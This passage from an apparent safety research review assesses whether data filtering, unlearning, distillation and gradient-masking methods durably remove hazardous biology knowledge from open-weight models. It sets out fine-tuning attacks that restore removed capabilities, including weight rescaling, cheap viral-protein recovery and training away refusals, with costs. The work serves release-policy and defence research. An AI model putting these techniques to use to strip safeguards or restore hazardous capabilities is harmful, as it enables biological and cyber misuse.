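Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of the attack still costs only about $50. They base this on the hardware time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, which works out to close to 10 hours on one H200, a high-end data-center chip. This is probably closer to what an attacker would pay than the $26 estimate based on counting operations.

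The filter does about as well by the gold standard as any removal method can, but the attacks were too small to show how close the cost of restoring the capability comes to the cost of training it from random weights.

### Rescaling the filtered model

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the result with a rescaling that changes a model's weights but not its outputs. They fine-tuned the original filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. They also ran the same attack on a filtered model rescaled to learn faster and an unfiltered one rescaled to learn more slowly. Rescaling took one pass over some of the weights and needed no data.

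The table shows averages over three runs. The held-out score comes from 100 questions that the attacker didn't train on.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
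| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The gap on held-out questions shrank from 14.7 points to 6. With only 100 questions, a score near 55% has a sampling error of about 5 points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the earlier tamper resistance was simply an artifact of how the weights were scaled. They later limit this conclusion to the runs and budget they tested, which fits the evidence better. They compared a rescaled filtered model with an unrescaled unfiltered model, but an attacker could rescale either one. If rescaling also made the unfiltered model train faster, the difference between the two might return. They also used one learning rate for every model. A higher rate might have helped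 the filtered model without any rescaling, as it did in their earlier experiments.

The attack trained the model on exam questions, whereas the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used scientific papers. Even if rescaling helps a model learn exam questions faster, it may not help it learn virology from papers faster.

The result for the slowed unfiltered model may be the more important one. It took longer than the filtered model to reach 60% and scored slightly lower on held-out questions, although no knowledge had been removed from it. A developer could therefore make a model look as resistant as a filtered one without removing anything. Slow recovery under one attack is poor evidence that knowledge is gone. Future tests of filtering should rescale both models and tune the learning rate for each.

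### Protein models that relearned viruses for under $80

Language models are expensive to retrain, so few studies continue an attack until it fully restores the removed capability. Maiwald and colleagues did so with their smaller protein models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. At every size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

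The models learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. The researchers also tested how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, using the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements. With the filter that removed only the viral proteins themselves, the largest model's correlation fell by 0.124 on viral proteins and hardly changed on others. As with Rathi and Radford's medical filter, the filter's effect grew with model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 without the filter but only by 0.071 with it.

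The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size at filling in viral sequences. They checked progress only at intervals, so each cost is known only as a range.

| Parameters | Operations to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 × 10^18 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 | $14 to $15 |
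| 3 billion | 14 to 24 × 10^18 | $47 to $79 |

These prices assume $4 an hour for an H100, another data-center chip, running at about a third of its top speed. They cover the group of viral proteins that includes proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. Performance on proteins from viral pathogens of concern, the most worrying group, recovered sooner, for about $4 to $6 at 650 million parameters.

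At 3 billion parameters, recovery took at most about 0.4% as many tokens as pretraining, so the filter fell far short of making recovery as hard as training from random weights.

The evidence is less clear on whether larger models would be safer. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, but Rathi and Radford found that the share of compute needed shrank in language models. The growth is clear from 150 million to 650 million parameters, but the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion overlap, at roughly one billion tokens each. If the amount of text stayed the same, restoring the capability in a model a hundred times larger than the largest one here would cost under $8,000. The trends are also less certain because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

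An attacker may be able to recover part of the capability without viral data. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly reports that simple linear probes can extract hazardous signals that a biological model already contains.

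The protein study is more informative than earlier attacks on the genome model Evo 2 because it uses matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models. The Evo 2 attacks showed that fine-tuning on the excluded viruses improves the model's performance, but there was no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

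Developers who have already trained a model can't filter its training data without starting again. As an alternative, Lee and colleagues first suppress the capability with ordinary unlearning, then train a new network from random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new network doesn't inherit any traces of the capability left in the old weights.

"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" tested copying an unlearned model into a new network, using three unlearning methods on Korean and arithmetic tasks. It fine-tuned each resulting network on the removed material at several learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. Copying slowed relearning in every case. In some cases the new network relearned about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material, which puts r close to 1.

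The result depends on how well the first step works. The weakest case was RMU on arithmetic. It left the original model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, the skills to be kept, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, the skills to be removed. The best method left it with 80% and 1.3%. Copying can't repair a model that has already lost useful skills, and it may pass on any unwanted skill that still shows in the outputs.

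Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then trains the model to copy its own undamaged outputs. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and with both settings at 1 the model starts again from random weights. More damage makes the model harder to restore but costs more to repair.

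At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. Pretraining a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $47,000, so UNDO would cost $28,000 to $38,000. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the cost of training, so filtering is much cheaper for a developer who plans ahead. UNDO's advantage is that it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data. Its extra cost also matters less to developers who already copy large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run.

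The evidence for parity with a never-exposed model comes from models of about 100 million parameters and two clear-cut skills. Hazardous virology overlaps with ordinary biology, so it is harder to separate out than Korean is from English. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but that is a weaker result than parity. Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments with noise in image classifiers gave consistent results, which makes it more likely that the benefit comes from disturbing the whole network.

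### Keeping the knowledge in weights the developer can delete

Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, prepares for removal during pretraining by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 other internal units in each layer. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, the algorithm switched the reserved weights off so the model learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

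This tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. When the labels miss some biology text, the model still tends to store what it learns from that text in the reserved weights, because it already uses them for biology. The researchers measured this with Spanish and English children's stories. A 64-million-parameter model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after the reserved weights were deleted, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights in larger models, although the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

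In the Wikipedia relearning test, which mixed equal amounts of biology and other text, the SGTM model needed slightly more biology text to recover than the model trained without the biology articles. It tied with a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

SGTM therefore matches a never-exposed model on this test. Its apparent lead over the lighter filter may not mean much, because SGTM also left the model slightly worse at general text. A lightly filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same level of general performance, recovered at a similar rate to the SGTM model in the later part of the attack.

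The comparison with the original training is also favorable. That training included about 137 million tokens of biology text (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and the attack used 92 million, about two-thirds as many. Including the other text in its mixture, the attack used about 5% as many tokens as the whole training run. That is still far less than training from random weights would take, but a much larger share than in the protein models.

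Part of the reason is that the whole training run was small. The model was too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so this experiment can't show whether SGTM would do as well in a model capable enough to be dangerous.

### The methods side by side

Filtering, copying into a new network and SGTM can all roughly match a never-exposed model. In attacks that ran to full recovery, no method has made restoring the capability take nearly as much training as starting from random weights. The percentages below compare the tokens used in an attack with those used in pretraining, and they would change with a different pass mark or kind of training text.

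| Method | Parity with a never-exposed model? | Near the cost of random weights? | How far researchers pushed the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, in Shilov and colleagues' test | No, r is about 0.15 | No, about 0.7% | To full recovery, in a small model |
| TAR | Not measured | No, 66 updates on exam questions were enough | Mostly 500 steps in the original tests |
| LOCUS | Not measured | Not measured | Short fine-tuning only |
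| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | Yes by design, apart from what the filter missed | Unknown for papers; no for exam questions | 10,000 steps, about 0.055% |
| Filtering in protein models | Yes by design | No, at most about 0.4% | To full recovery |
| Copying into a new network, and UNDO | Yes in the best cases, at 100 million parameters | Not measured | Small budgets on small models |
| SGTM | Yes, at 254 million parameters | No, about 5% | To full recovery, in a small model |

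## Whether a removal claim could justify releasing the weights

The best removal methods can make a capability about as hard to restore as it would be to teach to a model that never had it. That result alone isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to publish the weights, because it gives only the relative cost of restoring the capability. An attacker has to pay the absolute cost, and can compare it with the cost of using some other model.

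### A price instead of a ratio

Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models match a never-exposed model by design, so r is 1, but restoring the missing ability cost less than $80. A model whose r is far below 1 can still be expensive to attack if training from scratch costs enough.

A release decision also depends on factors that restoration cost does not measure. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends weighing the added risk of publishing a model against the added benefit. Outsiders can audit an open-weight model, run it where sensitive data has to stay on site, and adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. But removing virology from a model would not reduce the risk, raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that malicious actors will study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

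### The price falls while the weights stay public

An attacker can save a copy of published weights and wait. Computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so the same attack tends to cost less each year. If the cost falls by a factor of g every year, then

restoration cost after t years = restoration cost today / g^t

The true rate for restoration attacks is uncertain. The table assumes two rates for illustration, starting from a barrier of $10 million.

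| Years after release | Cost if it halves each year | Cost if it falls threefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 1 | $5,000,000 | $3,330,000 |
| 3 | $1,250,000 | $370,000 |
| 5 | $312,500 | $41,000 |

If the cost of learning from scratch falls at the same rate, r doesn't change. A developer whose model had r = 1 at release could truthfully report r = 1 five years later, even if the cost of restoring the capability had fallen from a large company's budget to the price of a car.

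The formula also gives the time until an attacker with a fixed budget can afford the attack:

years of protection = log(restoration cost today / attacker's budget) / log(g)

If the cost of the attack falls by a factor of three each year, an attack that costs $10 million today will be too expensive for an attacker with $1 million for about 2.1 years, and for one with $100,000 for about 4.2 years. At that rate, making the attack ten times as expensive adds about 2.1 years, whatever it cost before.

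These figures cover only computing. Collecting data and paying skilled people may not get cheaper as quickly. If they cost a constant $50,000, the attack in the last row would cost $91,000 instead of $41,000. But a better attack can also lower the cost suddenly. The function-preserving rescaling cut one scrubbed BERT-tiny model's recovery from 280 updates to 25, the same proportional reduction as 2.2 years of prices falling threefold each year.

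Attackers' alternatives to restoring a removed capability also get easier over time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A capability found only in closed models today may reach a downloadable model within about a year, unless the developers of open models remove it. A removal that holds for two years could be enough if attackers will have an easier route by then anyway.

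### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer can also try to justify a release without claiming to have removed a capability. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss-120b. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to a "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

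Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect relevant data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch. That budget is at least 20,000 times the cost of the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which was roughly $50. Wallace and colleagues present it as what the adversary could spend, not as what OpenAI spent.

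The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without much effect on its general ability. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version, with a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at cybersecurity. They compared both versions with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

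In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but often only slightly. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. Its clearest lead was on a new test of troubleshooting experiments, where even the version without malicious fine-tuning did significantly better than the other open models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

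Fine-tuning hardly helped in cybersecurity. Every version scored at or below o3's level, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, and training on security puzzles did little to fix them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what open models already offered. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

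OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see what difference the halving made, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way, after training both to stop refusing. The models did about equally well on biology, so a developer that had relied on data reduction as evidence of removal would have been wrong here.

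### How far the test can be trusted

Failing to reach High under one set of attacks doesn't prove that nobody could reach it. The training sets were fairly small and the tools simple, and the researchers didn't try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. They thought extra biology data might not help an attacker much in the short term, but they listed not testing this as a limitation.

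The comparison with other open models probably overstates the relative risk of gpt-oss, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and so underestimated what an attacker could get from the others. The tests are the main source of uncertainty, since most use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and some have margins of error several points wide.

A deeper problem is that each release changes the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose a developer may publish any model that is at most 5% more capable than the best open one, on some agreed scale. Ten successive releases could raise the level by 63%, although each step is small. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

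The absolute limit in OpenAI's test was the High threshold, and this kind of argument fails once a fine-tuned model crosses it. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models might cross it if progress continued. They suggested that safe releases would then need new methods, including ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and cited TAR and self-destructing models as examples. A removal claim would therefore matter most for a model too capable to pass OpenAI's test.

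### Later releases and their release zones

The AI company Thinking Machines followed a similar approach in 2026 with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, early access for four outside organizations, and fine-tuned versions that comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models gave. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

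The company's fine-tuning test, as described, was narrower than OpenAI's. The company trained the models to comply, not to become better at biology or hacking, so the test shows what happens when the refusals are removed but gives less evidence of what a well-funded attacker could add. Its comparison with existing open models was broader, though. OpenAI had relied on test scores, while the company called matching those models "important but not sufficient" and also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or its ease of customization, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

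Thinking Machines treats removal as an open research question. It suggests that much dangerous biology depends on particular findings, such as protocols and experimental conditions, which a model might not learn if developers withheld the documents containing them. It also concedes that a capable model might work out what developers filtered out.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives safeguards that survive tampering a more formal role. Its authors, Concordia AI and Z.AI, sort models into three zones:

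- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with mitigations in place. The developer should release the model in stages, restrict who gets it, or offer access through an interface while it evaluates a release of the weights.
- Red: the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, and the developer suspends the release.

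Durability matters most when deciding whether a model is green or yellow. Publishing a yellow model removes the controls a company could otherwise use to manage it, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether the safeguards in the weights survive further training. A removal that held up against a well-resourced attacker could move a model from yellow to green, but if the removal failed after a few steps of training, the model would stay yellow however well it behaved before anyone altered it.

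The framework doesn't specify how much money or training a safeguard must withstand. It describes tiers of attackers by their skills and resources but gives no budgets for them. It calls for a judgment that also considers how well society could absorb the harm, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. According to the framework, estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models, and developers should report this.

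Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an interface, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and exposes problems while the developer can still change course, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

### What the European code requires

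The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to setting an attacker budget, though for safeguards rather than capability removal. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers' safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and requires developers to take their release strategy into account. It does not specify how many fine-tuning steps, training examples or dollars an attack must require.

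The same document is much more precise about outsiders who try to steal the weights. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Developers must count such groups among those their security has to keep out. The duty to guard the weights ends when the developer publishes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

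A similar budget would be a natural threshold for tampering. Anyone willing to spend €1 million on stealing a model could spend it on altering a freely available one, and the adversary OpenAI imagined had about as much. The filtered protein models fall short of that threshold by a factor of more than 10,000.

Other parts of the code would make a removal claim more honest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), tests must be as effective at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, with fine-tuning as one possible method. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that risk assessments have to consider forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and computing use, which determine how quickly a removed capability becomes easier to restore. Developers must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability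 and for safeguards that fail. They must state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, which is close to setting an expiry date.

One shortcut in the code could reward developers for suppressing a capability rather than removing it. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one partly because it scores no higher on quick benchmarks, and a model with a suppressed capability would meet that condition. The code also requires that no known difference between the models could materially increase the risk. An easy way to restore the capability would be such a difference, but the developer would know about it only if they had looked for it.

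The code has limited force. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Elsewhere, developers are even less bound by a common rule. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish advanced models, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

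### How much resistance is enough

Deng and colleagues want restoration to cost at least as much as training from scratch. Unlike a threshold in dollars, this standard doesn't require guessing what attackers can spend, and it stays valid as computing gets cheaper because both costs fall together. Its weakness is the choice of baseline. For a release decision, the useful baseline is the best model that attackers can already download.

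Shah and colleagues take the less strict view that any added cost reduces risk. This is right for accidents and casual misuse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. It is less convincing for determined attackers, since one team can restore a capability and share the result. The argument also holds only if the developer would have published the model anyway. If a company publishes a model only because restoring the capability would cost an attacker $50, attackers gain a way to get the capability that they didn't have before. Added cost is therefore a good reason to choose the treated version when a developer is publishing anyway, but a poor reason to decide to publish.

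A more pessimistic view is that lasting resistance to fine-tuning is impossible against an attacker who has the weights and decent resources, but that individual facts may still be removable. The record supports the first claim, since attackers gain a lot from a little extra effort, such as trying another learning rate, and defenders struggle to block each new variation. The second is plausible because training on other material can't restore a fact that has left no trace in the weights. But an attacker can look up a published fact and put it in the training data or the prompt, so removing facts protects best where the missing information is scarce and hard to deduce.

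This suggests that removal has better prospects in biology than in cybersecurity. If Thinking Machines is right that dangerous biology depends on specific findings, developers can target those findings for removal. In OpenAI's experiment, however, a lack of general skill at long tasks limited gpt-oss's hacking more than a lack of security knowledge did. A developer could hardly remove that skill without ruining the model as a programming assistant. The cybersecurity problem is also pressing, because by April 2026 Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance.

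Guaranteeing removal may require cryptography, hardware or a different model architecture. Rosati and colleagues showed that attackers can undo a broad class of defences by enlarging the model, and concluded that future work needs methods that do more than control the speed of training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes early proposals for models that run, or accept changes, only after an authorized decryption step. It adds that nobody has demonstrated these proposals at the scale of the leading models, and that designs with detachable modules for dangerous knowledge have worked only at small scale.

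Even if these methods mature, they would change what the developer is giving away. Locked weights would require users to get permission to alter the model, which removes what makes open weights attractive. Hosted fine-tuning already lets users alter a model on the developer's terms, so locked weights would have to offer something more, such as private use without an internet connection. A detachable module is different because users would have full control of everything the developer published.

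### A removal claim that a developer could defend

A defensible claim has to be narrow and specific enough for someone else to test and refute. The table gives an example claim for the virology model, dated January 1, 2027, with invented results.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | Answering questions on hazardous virology from memory, without documents or a search engine |
| Test and pass mark | 500 unpublished four-option questions; the pass mark is 60% and the released model scores 31% |
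| Baseline | A model of the same design, trained without virology, reached 60% for $50,000 of computing |
| Best other model | The cheapest route through another downloadable model cost $15,000 |
| Attack family | Fine-tuning of some or all weights, reinforcement learning, editing and pruning, with tuned learning rates, with and without function-preserving rescaling, using any public text |
| Left out | Attackers who already have another model with the capability |
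| Largest budget tested | $50,000 of computing in one run; no attack reached 60% |
| Attackers covered | Those with up to $10,000 for computing |
| Expiry | June 1, 2028, or earlier if anyone reaches 60% for $10,000 or less |

The expiry date follows from the gap between the budget tested and the budget covered. If costs fall threefold a year, an attack that costs $50,000 in January 2027 will cost about $10,500 seventeen months later. The claim also needs a condition for ending it early, because the budget tested is only five times the budget covered, and a discovery as effective as the rescaling of BERT-tiny could invalidate the claim at once.

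Raising the tested budget is expensive because the developer has to spend that budget on every run. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack with 40 settings each, or 360 runs per model. At $50,000 a run, that would cost $18 million. A developer could instead run all 360 for $100 each and continue only the best setting of each kind to $50,000, for a total of $486,000. However, the setting that looks best at $100 may not be the one that restores the capability by $50,000.

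The claim supports publishing the weights as far as virology from memory is concerned. An attacker can already get the capability for $15,000 through another model, and none of the tested attacks on this model succeeded, even with $50,000. The tests therefore found no cheaper route that publishing the weights would open. The claim would not show that the public is safe. At the same assumed rate, the cost of using the other model would drop below $10,000 in less than five months, long before the claim expired.

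The developer would still need to test the model with access to a search engine, as OpenAI did, and compare it with other models that have the same tools. It would also need separate evidence for every other dangerous capability. The removal claim does not guarantee that other attacks would fail, because it is based only on the failure of the attacks that were tried.

The decision is harder if no other downloadable model is nearly as capable. The same test results would show that attackers with $10,000 probably couldn't restore the model's virology capability before June 2028, but the weights would still be public after that. The developer could argue that rivals will have published equally capable models by then. That may be a reasonable forecast, but if every developer relies on it, the first to release its weights will make it come true. For a model ahead of its open rivals, this kind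 of claim is better support for hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted users than for releasing the weights, because the developer can end either arrangement when the claim expires.

Once the weights are public, a developer can respond to an expired claim only by repeating the tests with current prices and attacks and publishing the results. If the model fails, nobody can recall it. In that case, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* turns to defences outside the model, such as checks by DNA suppliers on the sequences customers order.
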